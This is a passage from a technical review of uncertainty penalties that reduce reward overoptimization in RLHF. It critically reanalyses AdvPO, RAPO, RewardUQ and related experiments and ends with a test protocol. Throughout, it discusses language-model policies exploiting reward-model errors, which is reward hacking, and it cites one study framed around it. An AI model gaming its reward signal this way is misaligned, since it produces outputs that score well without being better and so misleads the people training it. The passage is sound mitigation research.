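2. Retrain the network and compute new embeddings for the same examples.
3. Find a positive semidefinite matrix that gives the new embeddings squared widths as close as possible to the old ones. Use it as the inverse of the starting matrix for the new features.
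4. Use the network's new last-layer weights as the starting estimate of the head.
5. Add the examples still in the buffer and continue as usual.

In the swapped case, an accuracy example with an old squared width of 0.01 and a length example with an old squared width of 0.25 restore the correct diagonal. Examples that mix accuracy and length determine the off-diagonal entries.

The method assumes that both the old and the new features represent the reward exactly, which Zahavy and Mannor themselves call a strong and possibly unrealistic assumption. They tested it on classification and regression problems and on a text sentiment-analysis task, and found that it improved performance when memory was limited. *Online Limited Memory Neural-Linear Bandits with Likelihood Matching* (Nabati, Zahavy and Mannor, 2021) developed a fully online version, which performed about as well as an unlimited-memory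 method on a variety of datasets.

Those results probably do not carry over to large reward models. A symmetric matrix for d = 4,096 has 8.4 million free entries, but each buffered comparison supplies only one equation. With 60,000 comparisons, many different matrices would match all the old widths but give different widths elsewhere, including on the unusual responses where the penalty matters most. Likelihood matching therefore makes sense only when the developer can no longer access the old comparisons.

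### What makes a learned representation good

Some bandit theory treats the choice of features as part of the problem. Papini, Tirinzoni and colleagues show in *Leveraging Good Representations in Linear Contextual Bandits* (2021) that several feature maps can all represent the same reward exactly yet lead to very different regret. In the best case, the features of the optimal actions, taken over all contexts, span the whole feature space. A learner that keeps choosing good actions then collects data in every direction, so its uncertainty shrinks without deliberate exploration, and LinUCB's total regret stays below a constant however long it runs. Their algorithm picks the best of several candidate representations and does almost as well as LinUCB would have with that one from the start.

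In *Scalable Representation Learning in Linear Contextual Bandits with Constant Regret Guarantees* (2022), Tirinzoni, Papini and colleagues extend the idea to features learned by neural networks. They train the network towards representations that fit the observed rewards and in which the features of the apparently optimal actions cover many directions.

These results concern a learner that keeps collecting rewards, but they also reveal a conflict for reward models. Suppose one embedding contains only quality, and another contains quality and formatting, with a true weight of zero on formatting. Both represent the reward exactly. Under the second embedding, a well-written answer in an unusual format has a large width, so the penalty lowers its score even though formatting does not affect the reward. The first embedding avoids this and needs less data. However, if formatting turns out to matter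 for some responses the policy produces later, the first embedding has collapsed and the second one's large width was a useful warning. The theory can favour compact features because it assumes that at least one candidate embedding represents the reward exactly on every response, but a developer can check this only on the responses that annotators have seen.

### Are pretrained features general enough?

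Zhang and colleagues defend the last-layer width by arguing that pretraining on huge amounts of text gives a language model general features, and that only the head depends closely on the preference data. If so, most of the uncertainty that matters would be about the head, and the elliptical width measures that uncertainty.

Zhang and colleagues cite three studies of retraining parts of a network. The best known is *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) by Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson. An image classifier may learn to recognise a bird by its background, because the two usually occur together in the training data. Freezing the network and retraining only its last layer, on a smaller dataset without this correlation, makes the classifier much more robust. The embedding must therefore have already contained the useful feature. They also cite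 experiments on weak-to-strong generalisation, in which researchers fine-tuned language models on noisy labels from a weaker model. A new last layer then fitted to correct labels still performed well.

This is good evidence against complete feature collapse, and when the premise holds, the width works as intended. Suppose an embedding has one coordinate for correctness and one for a confident tone, and in all 100 comparisons the chosen response is both more correct and more confident, with a difference of (1,1). M is then the same as in the earlier example of diagonal approximations, and a response that improves on its reference in both has a width of 0.10. A response that only sounds more confident has a width of 0.71, because we can't determine from the comparisons which property annotators rewarded.

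Fine-tuning can undo this by merging the two coordinates into their sum, divided by √2. The merged embedding fits the same comparisons equally well, so the Bradley–Terry loss does not favour the one that keeps the properties separate. After the merge, the response that only sounds confident has a width of 0.05 instead of 0.71.

The retraining studies froze the network before fitting the new head. Zhang and colleagues instead train every layer of their reward model on preferences, for up to three epochs, and then take the embeddings from the trained model, so their argument supports a frozen pretrained encoder better than it supports the model they use. The weak-to-strong experiments are closer to this setup because the noisy labels changed the features. They show that useful information survives fine-tuning, but they don't show that a width computed from those features is a valid error bar.

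Last-layer retraining also succeeds because someone has identified the misleading feature and collected data without it. In policy training, the developer usually doesn't know which feature the policy will exploit. In *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts* (2023), one of the three cited studies, Lee, Chen and colleagues also found that the best layers to retrain depend on how the data has changed. For corrupted images, retraining only the first few layers worked best.

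A developer can easily test this defence. If preferences matter only for the head, a head trained on frozen embeddings from the supervised model should predict held-out comparisons about as well as a fully fine-tuned reward model. If it does, the developer should use the frozen version, which avoids using the data twice and keeps the matrix current whenever new labels arrive. If the fine-tuned model is clearly more accurate, training on preferences has changed the lower layers in ways that improve prediction, and the last-layer width omits the uncertainty about those changes. Zhang and colleagues do not report this comparison.

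## Results of training language models with elliptical penalties

Most of what is known about training language models with an elliptical penalty comes from the AdvPO experiments in *Mitigating Reward Overoptimization via Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang et al., NeurIPS 2024), which used LLaMA-7B, a model from 2023. AdvPO beat ordinary PPO on both datasets, but most of the larger gain disappeared when PPO also received the reference responses.

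The experiments used Anthropic HH, a dataset of dialogues with an AI assistant, and TL;DR, a dataset of summaries of Reddit posts. The policy and the reward model both started from LLaMA-7B.

### Gold reward in the simulation

In the simulated experiments, Zhang and colleagues used a 13-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges. The model relabelled half of each dataset by sampling each preference according to its Bradley–Terry probability, and the researchers then mislabelled 30% of the pairs. The 7-billion-parameter proxy trained on these labels reached a validation accuracy of 69% on HH and 76% on TL;DR. If mislabelling meant reversing the label, no model could score above 70% on labels as noisy as the training set's. So either the TL;DR validation labels were cleaner, or the mislabelled pairs were given random labels, which were right half the time.

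PPO and AdvPO each ran for 1,500 steps with a KL coefficient of 0. Under PPO, the proxy reward rose sharply on both datasets while the gold reward peaked and then fell. Under AdvPO, the gold reward stayed high and the policy's KL divergence from its starting point stayed small. The average confidence width of the responses also stayed stable under AdvPO, but rose under PPO.

With β at 0, PPO's objective has no other term that keeps the policy near the initial one, so the simulation shows that the elliptical penalty limits how far the policy moves. A KL penalty does this too, but the comparison did not include one, so we can't tell whether the width also steered the policy in a better direction. The width might have done better than KL here, because the elliptical penalty helps most when the comparisons come from a model other than the policy, and an unknown language model wrote the HH responses.

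### Win rates with human preferences

In the second set of experiments, Zhang and colleagues trained the reward model on the original human preferences and set β to 0.05. They compared the trained policies in pairs on 200 HH prompts and 100 TL;DR prompts. GPT-4's verdicts depended on the order of the responses, so it judged each pair in both orders. A response won if GPT-4 preferred it both times. Otherwise, three people voted. Only the human vote could produce a tie, so people decided at least 49% of the HH pairs between AdvPO and PPO.

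The table converts the published percentages to counts and leaves out ties. The z values were calculated for this report as wins minus losses, divided by the square root of wins plus losses. If two policies were equally good, z would be above 2 or below −2 about 5% of the time.

| Comparison | HH wins–losses | z | TL;DR wins–losses | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-response penalty v. PPO | 67–54 | 1.2 | 50–30 | 2.2 |
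| Per-response penalty v. 3B ensemble | 79–62 | 1.4 | 64–26 | 4.0 |
| AdvPO v. PPO | 62–40 | 2.2 | 75–18 | 5.9 |
| AdvPO v. PPO with references | 71–50 | 1.9 | 55–39 | 1.7 |
| AdvPO v. AdvPO without references | 73–61 | 1.0 | 74–17 | 6.0 |
| AdvPO v. per-response penalty | 72–49 | 2.1 | 67–30 | 3.8 |
| AdvPO v. 3B ensemble | 86–61 | 2.1 | 77–20 | 5.8 |
| AdvPO v. LoRA ensemble | 131–38 | 7.2 | 84–16 | 6.8 |

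Two of these rows nearly isolate the effect of the width, because the methods they compare differ in little except the penalty. One compares the per-response penalty to PPO, and the other compares AdvPO to PPO with references. Three of the four z values in these rows are below 2. Over the two datasets combined, the per-response penalty wins 117 to 84 (z ≈ 2.3) and AdvPO wins 126 to 89 (z ≈ 2.5). In both rows, the policy trained with the width won about 58% of the comparisons that had a winner. The width probably helped, but far less than the 75–18 result suggests.

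### How much the references contributed

On TL;DR, AdvPO's odds of winning were 4.2 to 1 against PPO and 1.4 to 1 against PPO with references. If odds multiply across comparisons, as they do under the Bradley–Terry model, PPO with references would beat plain PPO by about 3 to 1. On a log scale, the width then accounts for about a quarter of AdvPO's advantage over PPO on TL;DR, and the references account for the rest. By the same calculation, the width accounts for about 80% of a much smaller advantage on HH, but so few HH pairs had a winner that this split is close to a guess.

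Reference responses do not change which policy is best for PPO, so their benefit must come from easier optimisation. Subtracting the reward of a reference response to the same prompt removes the arbitrary constant in that prompt's rewards, which gives PPO a less noisy signal. AdvPO's objective includes the same subtraction, so its 74–17 win over the version without references reflects both this effect and the references' influence on the worst-case head.

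On TL;DR, the penalty seems to have barely helped the version without references, since AdvPO beat that version by nearly the same margin as it beat plain PPO. This fits the earlier calculation, in which a component shared by all responses to a prompt accounted for most of the worst-case change to the head.

Zhang and colleagues attribute AdvPO's win over the per-response penalty to its being less pessimistic, but the TL;DR results suggest that its use of references was responsible. AdvPO beat the per-response penalty by 2.2 to 1 and the version of AdvPO without references by 4.4 to 1, which suggests that the per-response penalty would beat AdvPO by about 2 to 1 if neither used references. On HH, the same indirect comparison slightly favours AdvPO without references. Neither result is precise enough to show whether being less pessimistic helps, and Zhang and colleagues did not compare the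 two methods directly without references.

### Checkpoints and training runs

Zhang and colleagues also picked the final model differently for PPO and AdvPO. For PPO, they took the checkpoint with the highest validation reward, and for AdvPO, one with a high validation reward and no continuous increase in uncertainty. Only AdvPO's rule guards against picking an overoptimised checkpoint, so part of its advantage could come from using the width to decide when to stop, which doesn't require a penalty in the objective. One could test this by computing the widths for PPO's saved checkpoints and applying AdvPO's rule to them.

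In Yu and colleagues' best-of-n experiment on grade-school mathematics, the penalty raised accuracy by nearly 10 points at the largest pool size. The gain shrinks to about 3 points when each method is used at its best pool size, where accuracy was 82.6% with the penalty and 79.3% with reward alone. However, finding the best pool size requires some measure of true quality.

The z values also leave out variation between training runs, because they measure only the uncertainty from judging each trained policy on a limited number of prompts. Reinforcement learning can produce noticeably different policies from different random seeds, and the published win rates have no error bars to show how large this variation is.

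### Were the ensembles a fair match?

The first ensemble baseline used three reward models of three billion parameters each, based on OpenLLaMA, an open reproduction of LLaMA. Together they have nine billion parameters, slightly more than AdvPO's single reward model, so the comparison is reasonable for a developer with limited memory.

The comparison with the ensemble is a poor test of the uncertainty measure because the ensemble also scored responses with its smaller models. A weaker average reward could therefore explain its losses even if its uncertainty estimates were good. A cleaner experiment would use the 7-billion-parameter reward throughout and change only whether the penalty came from the confidence width or the ensemble. Zhang and colleagues trained three 7-billion-parameter reward models, but used them only to study uncertainty, not to train a policy.

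An ensemble of three also gives a very noisy penalty. If its members' scores for a response are independent Gaussian draws, the standard error of the estimated variance is as large as the true variance. With five members, it is still 71% of the true variance.

The second baseline had five LoRA adapters of rank 32 on a shared model. Zhang and colleagues tried two versions, one with separately seeded adapters and one following the original method, and used the better one for each dataset. It still lost to AdvPO by 131–38 on HH, while plain PPO lost by 62–40. By the same indirect calculation, PPO without any penalty would beat the LoRA ensemble by about 2 to 1. A baseline that does worse than no penalty probably had weak reward models or a badly chosen coefficient. In the best-of-n experiments from *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble*, LoRA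 ensembles helped about as much as full ones.

Tuning may also have favoured AdvPO. Zhang and colleagues describe a search over four radii for their own method but none for the ensembles' coefficients. The win rates therefore support using a last-layer width instead of several smaller reward models when memory is limited, but they provide little evidence about how it compares with a well-tuned ensemble of equally good reward models.

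### Several linear heads on one network

The members of an ensemble can also share every layer except the last, in which case the ensemble's penalty is elliptical too. If m heads take the same embedding e as input, the variance of their scores is eᵀCe, where C, the sample covariance of their weight vectors, takes the place of M⁻¹.

The weakness of this replacement is that the covariance of m heads has rank at most m − 1, so ten heads with 2,048 weights each agree exactly on a subspace of at least 2,039 dimensions. The variance can still be a fair estimate for a typical response, because randomly initialised heads differ a little in most directions. But a policy that searches for high scores with low disagreement can exploit the many directions in which the heads agree, whereas M⁻¹ gives every direction some uncertainty.

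Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, put ten reward heads on the language model Gemma-2B and measured how much the heads disagreed on a public benchmark of response pairs. On reasoning questions, the variance of a response's score averaged 4.71, on a scale from 1 to 20, but the variance of the difference between the preferred and the rejected response averaged only 0.09. On ordinary chat questions, the figures were 4.22 and 2.37. On reasoning questions, therefore, the heads disagreed mostly about a constant common to both responses, which does not affect their ranking. A penalty based on single scores would have lowered both scores by almost the same amount.

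For policy training, Banerjee and colleagues used twenty heads on a fully fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B. The gold reward came from a separate reward model trained on human preferences. They compared ordinary PPO, PPO with 0.1 times the variance subtracted from the reward, and their own method, RAPO, which divides by the variance instead. RAPO's score for a response is

(r − c)/σ²

where σ² is the variance across heads and c is the average reward for that prompt, weighted by 1/σ².

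Suppose three responses have rewards of 12, 11 and 10 and variances of 4, 0.25 and 0.25. Subtracting 0.1 times the variance gives 11.6, 10.98 and 9.98, so the most uncertain response still ranks first. RAPO's scores are 0.36, 1.82 and −2.18, which put the second response well ahead.

The next table shows how likely the trained policy was to score lower than its starting point under the gold reward. The trust-region radius limits how far the policy may move and is unrelated to the confidence radius ρ.

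| Policy and method | Radius 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B, PPO | 15.5% | 16.2% | 20.2% | 26.7% | 37.8% |
| Pythia-1.4B, variance subtracted | 15.7% | 16.3% | 20.3% | 26.3% | 37.2% |
| Pythia-1.4B, RAPO | 14.8% | 16.3% | 18.7% | 21.5% | 24.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, PPO | 27.7% | 36.3% | 47.2% | 55.3% | 64.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, variance subtracted | 26.7% | 33.8% | 46.2% | 53.5% | 62.3% |
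| Qwen2.5-7B, RAPO | 7.0% | 5.5% | 5.8% | 5.2% | 4.7% |

Subtracting the variance barely changed the results. This is weak evidence against subtraction in general, because Banerjee and colleagues took the coefficient of 0.1 from earlier work on a different ensemble. With variances between 4 and 5, as in the Gemma heads, the penalty would be about half a point on a 20-point scale, and much of that would be the same for every response to a prompt.

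In simulated bandits with known true rewards and variances, a larger penalty coefficient did worse. With 50 options, the chance of ending up below the starting policy was 16% without a penalty, 17% with a coefficient of 0.1 and 29% with a coefficient of 1. Limiting the policy's movement most along uncertain directions reduced that chance to 5.5%. The bandit policy made only small changes, so overestimates and underestimates affected it about equally, and the penalty mostly pushed it towards low-variance options whatever their true reward. Pessimism helps more when a policy optimises hard enough to exploit overestimates.

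RAPO's large gain on Qwen2.5-7B shows that the disagreement between linear heads contained useful information, but RAPO also centres the rewards within each prompt, which removes the same arbitrary constant as AdvPO's reference responses do. A run with centred rewards and no variance term would show how much of the gain comes from centring alone.

### Best-of-n with a covariance penalty

Liu and colleagues come closest to the fixed-feature setting that the theory assumes. They fitted a linear head on the 2,048-dimensional embedding from the pretrained model OPT-1.3B, using 42,306 comparisons split 80/20 into training and test data. The comparisons came from a dataset with about 1,500 annotators in 75 countries. Mistral-7B generated 128 answers for each of 805 prompts, and a separate 7-billion-parameter reward model gave the selected answer its gold score.

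| Answers per prompt | Gold score, reward only | Gold score, with penalty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 253.0 | 254.7 | 1.7 |
| 40 | 294.7 | 299.8 | 5.1 |
| 60 | 276.2 | 281.9 | 5.7 |
| 80 | 258.9 | 261.6 | 2.7 |
| 128 | 244.3 | 249.7 | 5.5 |

The penalty raised the gold score by 0.7% to 2.2%, but it did not reduce overoptimization. As the number of answers increased from 40 to 128, the gold score fell by 50.5 points without the penalty and by 50.1 points with it.

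Liu and colleagues also added the penalty to three other selection rules. One subtracts a Wasserstein distance that measures how far an answer departs from the reference policy. With a pool of 128 answers, this rule scored 342.5 without the elliptical penalty and 345.9 with it. Subtracting the Wasserstein distance therefore improved on plain reward selection by 98 points, and the elliptical penalty added about 3 more. Across all four rules and five pool sizes, adding the elliptical penalty gave a higher score in 17 of 20 comparisons. This would be very unlikely to happen by chance if the comparisons were independent, but they all reuse the same prompts, rewards and widths, and the results have no error bars.

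The reward model was probably weak. Liu and colleagues used it to compare the chat models Zephyr-7B and Dolly-v2-7B on the same 805 prompts, counting a pair as a tie if the confidence interval for the difference in reward contained zero. Zephyr's win rate was 50.4%, which means it had only six more wins than losses. The intervals were also wider than necessary, because Liu and colleagues added the variances of the two answers as if their errors were independent, although the same estimated head scored both.

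### Later work

Few other experiments use elliptical penalties, and independent tests of AdvPO seem to be rare. As recently as June 2026, Hahami and colleagues described earlier pessimistic methods in RLHF as training ensembles and combining their scores in different ways.

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) uses a related regulariser that discourages responses with unusual internal features. To explain why it works, the paper derives an elliptical penalty with a reference vector. The penalty's matrix is the covariance of features from the model before reinforcement learning, rather than a sum over comparisons. The penalty therefore measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point, which makes it closer to a KL term than to an error bar on the reward. For the same responses, it would not change with the number of comparisons annotators had supplied.

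Other recent methods train the reward model to predict its own uncertainty. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) trains it to output a mean and a spread for each response, then calculates a penalty by comparing that distribution with those of recently sampled responses. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) predicts several quantiles of the reward and uses the width of the resulting interval in GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that scores each response relative to others for the same prompt. GRPO usually divides these relative scores by their standard deviation, so an elliptical penalty used with GRPO would still need embedding differences but not the rescaling step that AdvPO added to PPO.

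The largest policies in these elliptical-penalty experiments have about seven billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues name models of around 70 billion parameters as a next step. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), which penalises the variance across an ensemble of reward heads, leaves open how the approach performs in large proprietary systems.

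## Testing whether the width predicts reward error as the policy changes

Win rates show whether training with the penalty produced a better policy, but not whether the width was large on the responses that the reward model scored wrongly. Testing that requires responses from a policy in training and a gold reward for each. Zhang and colleagues ran such a test and found that the width rises with the reward error during training. *RewardUQ* compared the width with three other measures of uncertainty on a fixed benchmark, and the width did well. Neither result shows that the width can identify the badly scored responses at a given stage of training, which the penalty depends on.

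### Width and reward error during PPO

Zhang and colleagues used the simulated setup from the previous section. They saved PPO's responses every 10 steps and computed the gold reward, the proxy reward and the last-layer width. They also measured the disagreement among three 7-billion-parameter reward models and among three 3-billion-parameter ones.

On both datasets, the width increased as the gap between proxy and gold reward widened. The disagreement of the 3B ensemble followed the gap less closely, and on TL;DR it did not rise steadily. Using five 3B models instead of three did not help. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the smaller models learned the preferences poorly. The plots also show a single proxy reward, apparently the 7B model's, so the 3B ensemble may have done worse because it was tested on a different model's errors. The 7B ensemble would have been the fairer comparison, but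 Zhang and colleagues included it only for completeness and drew no separate conclusion about it.

They also tried a Gaussian process, which predicts a response's reward from those of similar responses. With a linear measure of similarity, it reduces to Bayesian linear regression, and its uncertainty reduces to the elliptical width. On HH, it performed about as well as the width. On TL;DR, its uncertainty rose significantly between steps 100 and 500, when proxy and gold reward still agreed, while the width stayed low. But they built the Gaussian process from 2,000 random training points, which for HH is about 1.3% of the roughly 153,000 responses used to compute the matrix M. The early rise on TL;DR may therefore reflect missing data rather than a weakness of the method.

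### Why a correlation across training steps is weak evidence

PPO without a KL term moves steadily away from the initial policy, and both the width and the reward gap grow as it does. Any two quantities that rise throughout training have a rank correlation of 1 across steps, so the step number would predict the gap just as well. The flat stretch on TL;DR is better evidence for the width, because the step number kept rising there. But it is one stretch on one dataset, and Zhang and colleagues present the results as plots without correlation coefficients.

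In the following example, width and error are highly correlated across stages, although the width contains no information about which responses have the wrong proxy reward. Each stage has four responses, and the error is the proxy reward minus the gold reward.

| Stage | Errors of the two responses with the smaller width | Errors of the two responses with the larger width |
|---|---|---|
| Early | −0.2 and 0.2 (width 0.08) | −0.2 and 0.2 (width 0.12) |
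| Middle | 0.8 and 1.2 (width 0.18) | 0.8 and 1.2 (width 0.22) |
| Late | 1.8 and 2.2 (width 0.28) | 1.8 and 2.2 (width 0.32) |

Over all 12 responses, the correlation between width and error is 0.94, and the rank correlation is 0.91. Within each stage, both are exactly zero, because responses with the larger width have the same errors as those with the smaller width.

A developer could still use this width to decide when to stop training, since it rises as the proxy becomes less reliable. But it would be useless as a per-response penalty. PPO reinforces responses that score better than expected for their prompt, so a penalty affects training through how much it differs between responses available at the same time. In the late stage, a radius of 5 subtracts 1.6 from a response the proxy overrates by 1.8, but only 1.4 from one it overrates by 2.2.

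Pooling different prompts can cause the same problem. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) cites an audit by Landesberg that used 5,000 prompts with four candidate responses each. Differences between prompts dominated the overall correlation between a judge's scores and the labels, so it greatly overstated how well the judge could choose among the four responses to a prompt.

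The reward gap also depends on the scales of the two reward models. If the proxy learned exactly half of every gold reward difference, which can happen when it trains on noisy labels, it would still rank all responses correctly. But when the gold reward rose from 0 to 4, the proxy reward might rise only from 0 to 2, and the gap would grow to 2. In Zhang and colleagues' runs, the gold reward eventually fell while the proxy reward rose, so the late gap is a real error, but part of the earlier gap could be a difference in scale.

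### RewardUQ's comparison of four methods

*RewardUQ* tests uncertainty estimates without training a policy. It compares four methods:

| Method | Source of the uncertainty estimate | What it trains |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian linear head | Elliptical width | One linear head |
| MLP ensemble | Disagreement among 20 small two-layer networks | The small networks |
| LoRA ensemble | Disagreement among 8 adapters of rank 16 | Adapters and their heads |
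| DPO with dropout | Disagreement among 20 random dropout masks | The language model |

The last method computes the reward from how much DPO training raised or lowered a response's probability.

The base models came from two families. Qwen3 models are general language models, and the ones used here have 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Skywork-Reward-V2 models are Qwen3 models trained further on about 26 million preference pairs, and they have 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The comparison includes the LoRA ensemble and the dropout method only up to 4 billion parameters because they need more computation.

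The researchers chose hyperparameters on UltraFeedback, which has about 62,000 training comparisons, and then also trained on the Skywork preference dataset (77,000) and the preference data for the Tulu 3 model (273,000). They evaluated every model on RewardBench, a public set of response pairs covering chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning.

The main measure is the same ranking score that helps a developer choose the radius. Let a be the share of pairs that the model ranks correctly, CT the share that it ranks correctly with confidence (with reward intervals that do not overlap), and CF the share that it ranks wrongly with confidence. The score is

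CT/(a + α(1 − a)) − CF/((1 − a) + αa)

With α = 0, the score compares how often correct and wrong predictions are confident, regardless of the model's accuracy. With α = 1, it is CT − CF, which favours accurate models. *RewardUQ* uses α = 0.2 as a compromise.

Even at 0.2, accuracy has a large effect. A model that ranks 90% of pairs correctly and has no uncertainty estimate is confident about everything and scores 0.62. A model that ranks 70% correctly might be confident about only 40% of pairs, ranking 38% of all pairs correctly and 2% incorrectly with confidence. It scores only 0.45, even though its confidence is highly informative. A high ranking score can therefore come from a good reward model with poor error bars.

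*RewardUQ* also reports a bound-calibration error, computed over groups of pairs with similar bounds on the preference probability. A group with an average lower bound of 0.70 and an observed frequency of 0.66 contributes 0.04, weighted by its share of the pairs. If the observed frequency is at least 0.70, the group contributes nothing. Upper bounds give the same total because swapping the two responses turns an upper bound into a lower one.

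### What RewardUQ found

The Bayesian linear head had the highest ranking score in most settings, but it scored below the MLP ensemble on UltraFeedback. *RewardUQ* makes no general recommendation because no method was best everywhere. The ensemble may have done better on UltraFeedback because part of the reward was not linear in the embedding, so its small nonlinear networks could fit that part and the linear head could not. The ranking score cannot confirm this because it combines accuracy and confidence.

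The choice of base model affected the results more than the choice of method. Starting from a Skywork model improved both accuracy and the share of confident correct predictions, especially for the linear head and the MLP ensemble, which keep the language model frozen. On general Qwen3 models, these two methods did worse than the LoRA ensemble and the dropout method, which also adapt the layers below the head.

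This result counts against Zhang and colleagues' defence of pretrained features, since the linear head on frozen Qwen3 embeddings performed worse than the methods that train more layers. The linear head did well when its embeddings came from a model already trained on 26 million preference pairs, about 420 times the size of the UltraFeedback training set. In that case, the confidence width measures the uncertainty from fitting the head to the smaller dataset but omits any uncertainty in what the embedding model learned from the larger one.

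The bounds were generally well calibrated. For the 0.6B and 4B Qwen3 models, the bound-calibration error was below 0.01 for all methods. Across all results it was typically below 0.04, though it rose sharply for the MLP ensemble on the 32B model. The ranking score improved by less and less as models grew, which *RewardUQ* attributes to larger models being overconfident.

The radius may also have affected how the methods ranked. It determines how many predictions count as confident, but *RewardUQ* fixed it at 0.5 for the linear head and at 2 standard deviations for the MLP ensemble and the dropout method, and tuned only the other hyperparameters.

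### Why a fixed benchmark does not test policy drift

The response pairs in RewardBench existed before any of these reward models, so nobody had optimised them to exploit a particular model's errors. A policy in training learns to exploit the errors of its reward model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, notes that an optimised policy may favour outputs that were rare or absent in the preference data. *RewardUQ* leaves out policy training to separate the quality of the estimates from the complications of PPO and DPO, and lists the lack of a reinforcement-learning test among its limitations.

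Choosing the highest-scoring response can by itself make an accurate error bar fail. Suppose reward errors are Gaussian and an interval of 1.96 standard deviations covers 95% of them. If a developer draws 128 equally good responses with independent errors and keeps the highest-scoring one, its error lies above the interval 96% of the time. More generally, Afrin and Shihab prove that the expected overstatement of the best of K responses is at most √(2v·log K) plus a constant for the prompt, where v is the variance if the errors are Gaussian. Without the constant, this limit is 3.1 standard deviations for 128 responses and 4.3 for 12,500.

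Drift also changes the mix of responses within each calibration group. For example, suppose a group has an average lower bound of 0.70, and the response the reward model scores higher wins 90% of pairs in a familiar style and 55% of pairs in an unfamiliar one. If 10% of benchmark pairs are unfamiliar, the overall win rate is 86.5% and the bound holds. If the policy's responses make 90% of pairs unfamiliar, the win rate falls to 58.5% and the bound fails, even though the reward model has not changed.

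Statistical guarantees have the same gap. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* adjusts its reward intervals until they cover a chosen share of calibration responses. This coverage carries over to new responses if they are exchangeable with the calibration set (roughly, drawn from the same distribution). Policy training breaks this assumption, so a developer would have to recalibrate the intervals on fresh labels as the policy changes. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) likewise proves one error bound for data without distribution shift and another for a method that reweights the training comparisons to account for the shift.

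### Other tests on changing policies

*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) tested its reward throughout training. The reward is a judge's calibrated probability that an answer is correct. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B for 100 steps and checked the reward against an answer key on all 25,600 answers the policy generated in each run. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true accuracy throughout, so the policy did not learn to exploit the judge. The probabilities also followed the true accuracy about twice as closely as those of an ordinary judge.

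This is encouraging evidence that calibration can hold under some policy drift. But it concerns the reward itself, not a separate error bar, and comes from a task whose answers a program can check. An average gap can also be small because overestimates and underestimates cancel.

Process reward models have an additional source of error because their target, the probability that the policy will finish a partial solution correctly, changes with the policy. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) separates the model's error under the policy that produced its training labels from the error that a change of policy adds. When a weaker policy completed the solutions, the reward model overestimated the chance of success on average, and more so on an unfamiliar mathematics benchmark. An elliptical width computed from the original labels would leave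 out the error added by the policy change, because more labels from the old policy would shrink the width without correcting that error. This problem does not arise for complete responses, since their quality does not depend on the policy that wrote them.

In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) found that two measures of unfamiliarity moved in opposite directions. They trained three versions of Qwen3-14B with DPO, using a weak, medium and strong KL constraint, then optimised each against an ensemble of three 1.7B reward models. Policies with a stronger constraint wrote responses whose embeddings were closer to the average embedding of the training data, but the ensemble disagreed more about the reward for those responses. Average disagreement rose from 1.80 with the weak constraint to 2.03 with the medium and 2.09 with the strong. The study did not compute an elliptical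 width, which depends on the directions that comparisons cover rather than the distance from an average.

The study's main claim, that a more cautious starting policy leads to more reward hacking, rests on weak evidence. With three policies, a perfect ordering arises by chance one time in six, so it cannot support the reported significance level of 0.05. The study defines the reward gap as normalised proxy reward minus normalised true reward and reports that it was mostly negative. A negative gap means that the true reward grew more than the proxy, but Sahoo and colleagues interpret it as overestimation by the proxy. The gap reached −3 million in one run, probably because the formula divides by the initial reward. A first batch with no correct answers, followed later by one with 36% correct, would produce a value of that size. The reported correlation between disagreement and the gap is also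 a correlation over time, so it has the weakness described above.

None of these studies reports how well a last-layer elliptical width predicts reward error among responses from the same stage of training.

### A test protocol

A developer with a trained reward model, its stored matrix and a source of gold labels can run this test:

1. Train a policy without the elliptical penalty. Save it at five stages, from the initial policy to well after the gold reward has peaked, and record the KL divergence at each stage.
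2. Choose 200 prompts that the reward model did not train on. At every stage, generate eight responses to each of them.
3. Subtract the rewards of a reference response to the same prompt from both the proxy and the gold reward. Fit one scaling factor on the initial policy's responses to put the gold differences on the proxy's scale, and keep it for all stages. The error is the proxy difference minus the rescaled gold difference.
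4. Compute the width of the embedding difference between the response and the reference. For each prompt at each stage, calculate the rank correlation between the width and the absolute error, then average over prompts but not over stages.
5. At each stage, count the share of errors within ρ·w, the share of overestimates beyond it and the share of underestimates beyond it.
6. Repeat step 4 with controls for response length, the length of the embedding difference, and the log of the ratio between the response's probability under the current and the initial policy.
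7. Train a second policy with the penalty and repeat steps 2 to 6 on its responses.

If width and reward error are unrelated, their rank correlation across eight responses to a prompt has a standard deviation of 0.38. Averaging over 200 prompts reduces this to 0.027, so the test can detect a true average correlation of 0.1.

Even a perfect width would not have a correlation near 1 with the absolute error, because it predicts only the typical size of an error. For example, if errors are Gaussian with a standard deviation exactly equal to the width, and half the responses have a width of 0.1 and half 0.3, the Pearson correlation is 0.51. With widths of 0.15 and 0.25, it is 0.31. A developer can estimate the correlation to expect by simulating errors from the measured widths.

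### Noise in the gold labels

Errors in the gold labels make the bound appear to fail more often than it does. Afrin and Shihab show that independent noise in a single gold score cannot be distinguished from an error shared by every judge in an ensemble, and they remove the effect of this noise by using two gold scores. The same method works here because, if q₁ and q₂ are gold scores with independent errors that average zero, the product (r − q₁)(r − q₂) equals the true squared error on average. For a true error of 0.5 and gold noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, a single gold score gives an average squared error of 0.50, while the product averages 0.25, the correct value. The developer can sort the responses by width, split them into four equal groups, and check whether the average product in each group rises with w².

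The two scores should come from different sources, such as a program that checks answers and a separate judge, not from two related language models.

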